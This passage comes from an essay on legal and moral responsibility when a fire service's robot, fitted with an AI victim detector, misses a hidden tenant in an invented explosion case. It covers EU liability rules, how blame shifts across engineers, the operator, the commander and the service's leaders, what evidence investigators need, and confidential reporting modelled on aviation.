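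The EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National law therefore still governs negligence claims against a fire service. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, and the law has not yet changed.

### A hypothetical case: the room reported clear

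In this invented case, a gas explosion wrecks a block of flats in an EU country that has adopted the new rules, and the fire service sends a newly bought robot into a bedroom. Its victim detector draws a box around anyone it detects. A tenant is lying unconscious behind a fallen wardrobe with one dusty forearm showing, but the detector draws no box. The operator sees nobody and reports, "Bedroom clear." The commander moves the crew to the next flat, and the tenant dies an hour later.

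According to its manual, the detector finds 95% of people in full view but only 50% of those who are mostly covered. The operator learned this in training.

| Role | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they were bound to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | The detector misses half of the people who are mostly covered | The screen could have marked the area behind the wardrobe as unseen | Test the detector and disclose its limits |
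| Operator | The wardrobe hid part of the floor | The operator could have moved the robot or reported the hidden area | Report what the robot could not see |
| Commander | Only that the room was "clear" | The commander could have asked what the robot had missed, or sent a dog | Check how good the search was before moving the crew |
| Leaders of the fire service | The detector's limits and how crews reported searches | They could have banned the word "clear" for rooms that only a robot had searched | Train crews and give them a safe way to report |

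The operator and the commander both failed in their duties, but in small ways that better reporting rules would probably have prevented. If the search form offered only "clear" and "not clear", the service's leaders bear more responsibility than either of them. The engineers disclosed the limit, so the case against them is weaker, though they could have designed a better screen.

The family might still lose a negligence claim. Suppose doctors conclude that the tenant would have had a 40% chance of surviving if the crew had stayed. Many courts would reject the claim because they require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the death. Even if the claim failed, the service would owe the family an explanation.

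#### An undisclosed limit

If the manual had given only the 95% figure, although the manufacturer's tests had found the 50% one, the operator would have had good reason to trust a screen with no boxes on it. This is close to the split that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which the engineers know the limit and the commander relies on a detector that seems better than it is.

Most of the responsibility moves to the manufacturer, and the family's product claim becomes much stronger because the instructions were misleading. The operator still bears some responsibility, because the wardrobe was in plain view and anyone would know without a manual that a camera can't see through it.

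#### An untrained operator

Now suppose the manual was complete, but the service had given the controls to a firefighter who had driven the robot only once. The firefighter made the same mistake as the trained operator but deserves less blame, because the important decision was to put an untrained person on the duty list. The service's leaders should answer for that decision, and so should the commander if he or she knew about it.

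The firefighter still had a duty to tell the commander about the lack of training. How much blame the firefighter deserves for staying silent depends on what would have happened if they had spoken up. If the service punished people who refused a task, its leaders are also responsible for the silence.

#### An ignored warning

Finally, suppose a trained operator saw the notice "View partly blocked" and dismissed it. The operator is more to blame here than in the other versions. But if the same notice had appeared in 45 of the last 50 rooms, and nobody had been hidden in any of them, the engineers would share the blame for a warning that people had learned to ignore. The service would also share it if crews had complained and it had done nothing.

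If the operator had passed the warning on, the commander would be responsible for the decision to move the crew. Leaving a half-searched bedroom could have been the right choice if someone was shouting for help in the next flat and only one crew was available. The commander would have to explain that choice to the family even if it was right.

### What investigators need

Investigators need the right records to tell these versions apart. The command log would show whether the operator turned the camera towards the wardrobe. The video needs to include everything on the operator's screen, because the raw camera picture would not show whether a box or notice appeared. The radio recording would settle whether the operator said "clear" or "clear as far as I can see". Training records would show whether the operator had practised with this detector.

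Investigators also need the exact software version and settings the robot used during the mission. If the manufacturer later updates the detector, rerunning the video may produce a detection box that did not appear during the mission. The service should therefore take the robot out of use and copy its software before anyone installs an update.

The clocks have to match too. Suppose the robot's clock runs 20 seconds ahead of the radio recorder's. If the robot logs the notice at 14:05:10 and the recorder logs the operator's report at 14:05:00, the notice came 10 seconds before the report, even though the logs show it 10 seconds after.

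If the manufacturer holds some of the evidence, the European Union's directive lets a court order it to disclose what is relevant once the family has shown that its claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A&O Shearman reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. A fire service could therefore have to hand over its video even if nobody has sued it.

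An investigation should not stop at "operator error." Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading aviation accident investigator, who argued in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted investigators to distinguish errors caused by aircraft design, ignorance, deliberate bad practice, the environment, and psychological or social pressures. Such categories could have helped the Hurricane Ian researchers, who counted a software bug that tilted the camera as a crew error.

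To help distinguish a careless operator from a bad system, investigators can mix the bedroom video with videos of empty rooms and show them to ten other trained operators without mentioning the death. If seven of them also report the bedroom clear, replacing the original operator will not prevent another death.

### Honest reports and accountability

An operator who expects to lose their job has good reason not to mention the dismissed notice. Aviation has partly solved this problem. In the US, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

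A rescue service could similarly promise not to discipline people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. It should state in advance that the promise excludes deliberate misconduct, such as deleting a video. The promise would protect an operator who dismissed a notice that everyone ignored, but not one who switched off the warning system to save time.

When someone dies, the service needs two separate inquiries, one to prevent another death and one to decide who should answer for this one. Both can use the command log, the video and the radio recording, so keeping the operator's interview confidential doesn't hide what happened. US law similarly keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on transport accidents out of damages suits but lets lawyers use the facts its investigators collect. A fire chief can promise not to discipline an operator but can't stop a court from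 demanding the interview, so keeping it confidential would require a law.

The family should not have to wait for both inquiries to finish. The service can tell them early what the robot saw and what the crew reported. Its leaders can take responsibility for the search form before they know whether the operator was careless. The service could also offer compensation without requiring the family to prove fault. The family would then have less need to prove that the operator was careless, and the operator would have less to fear from telling the truth.
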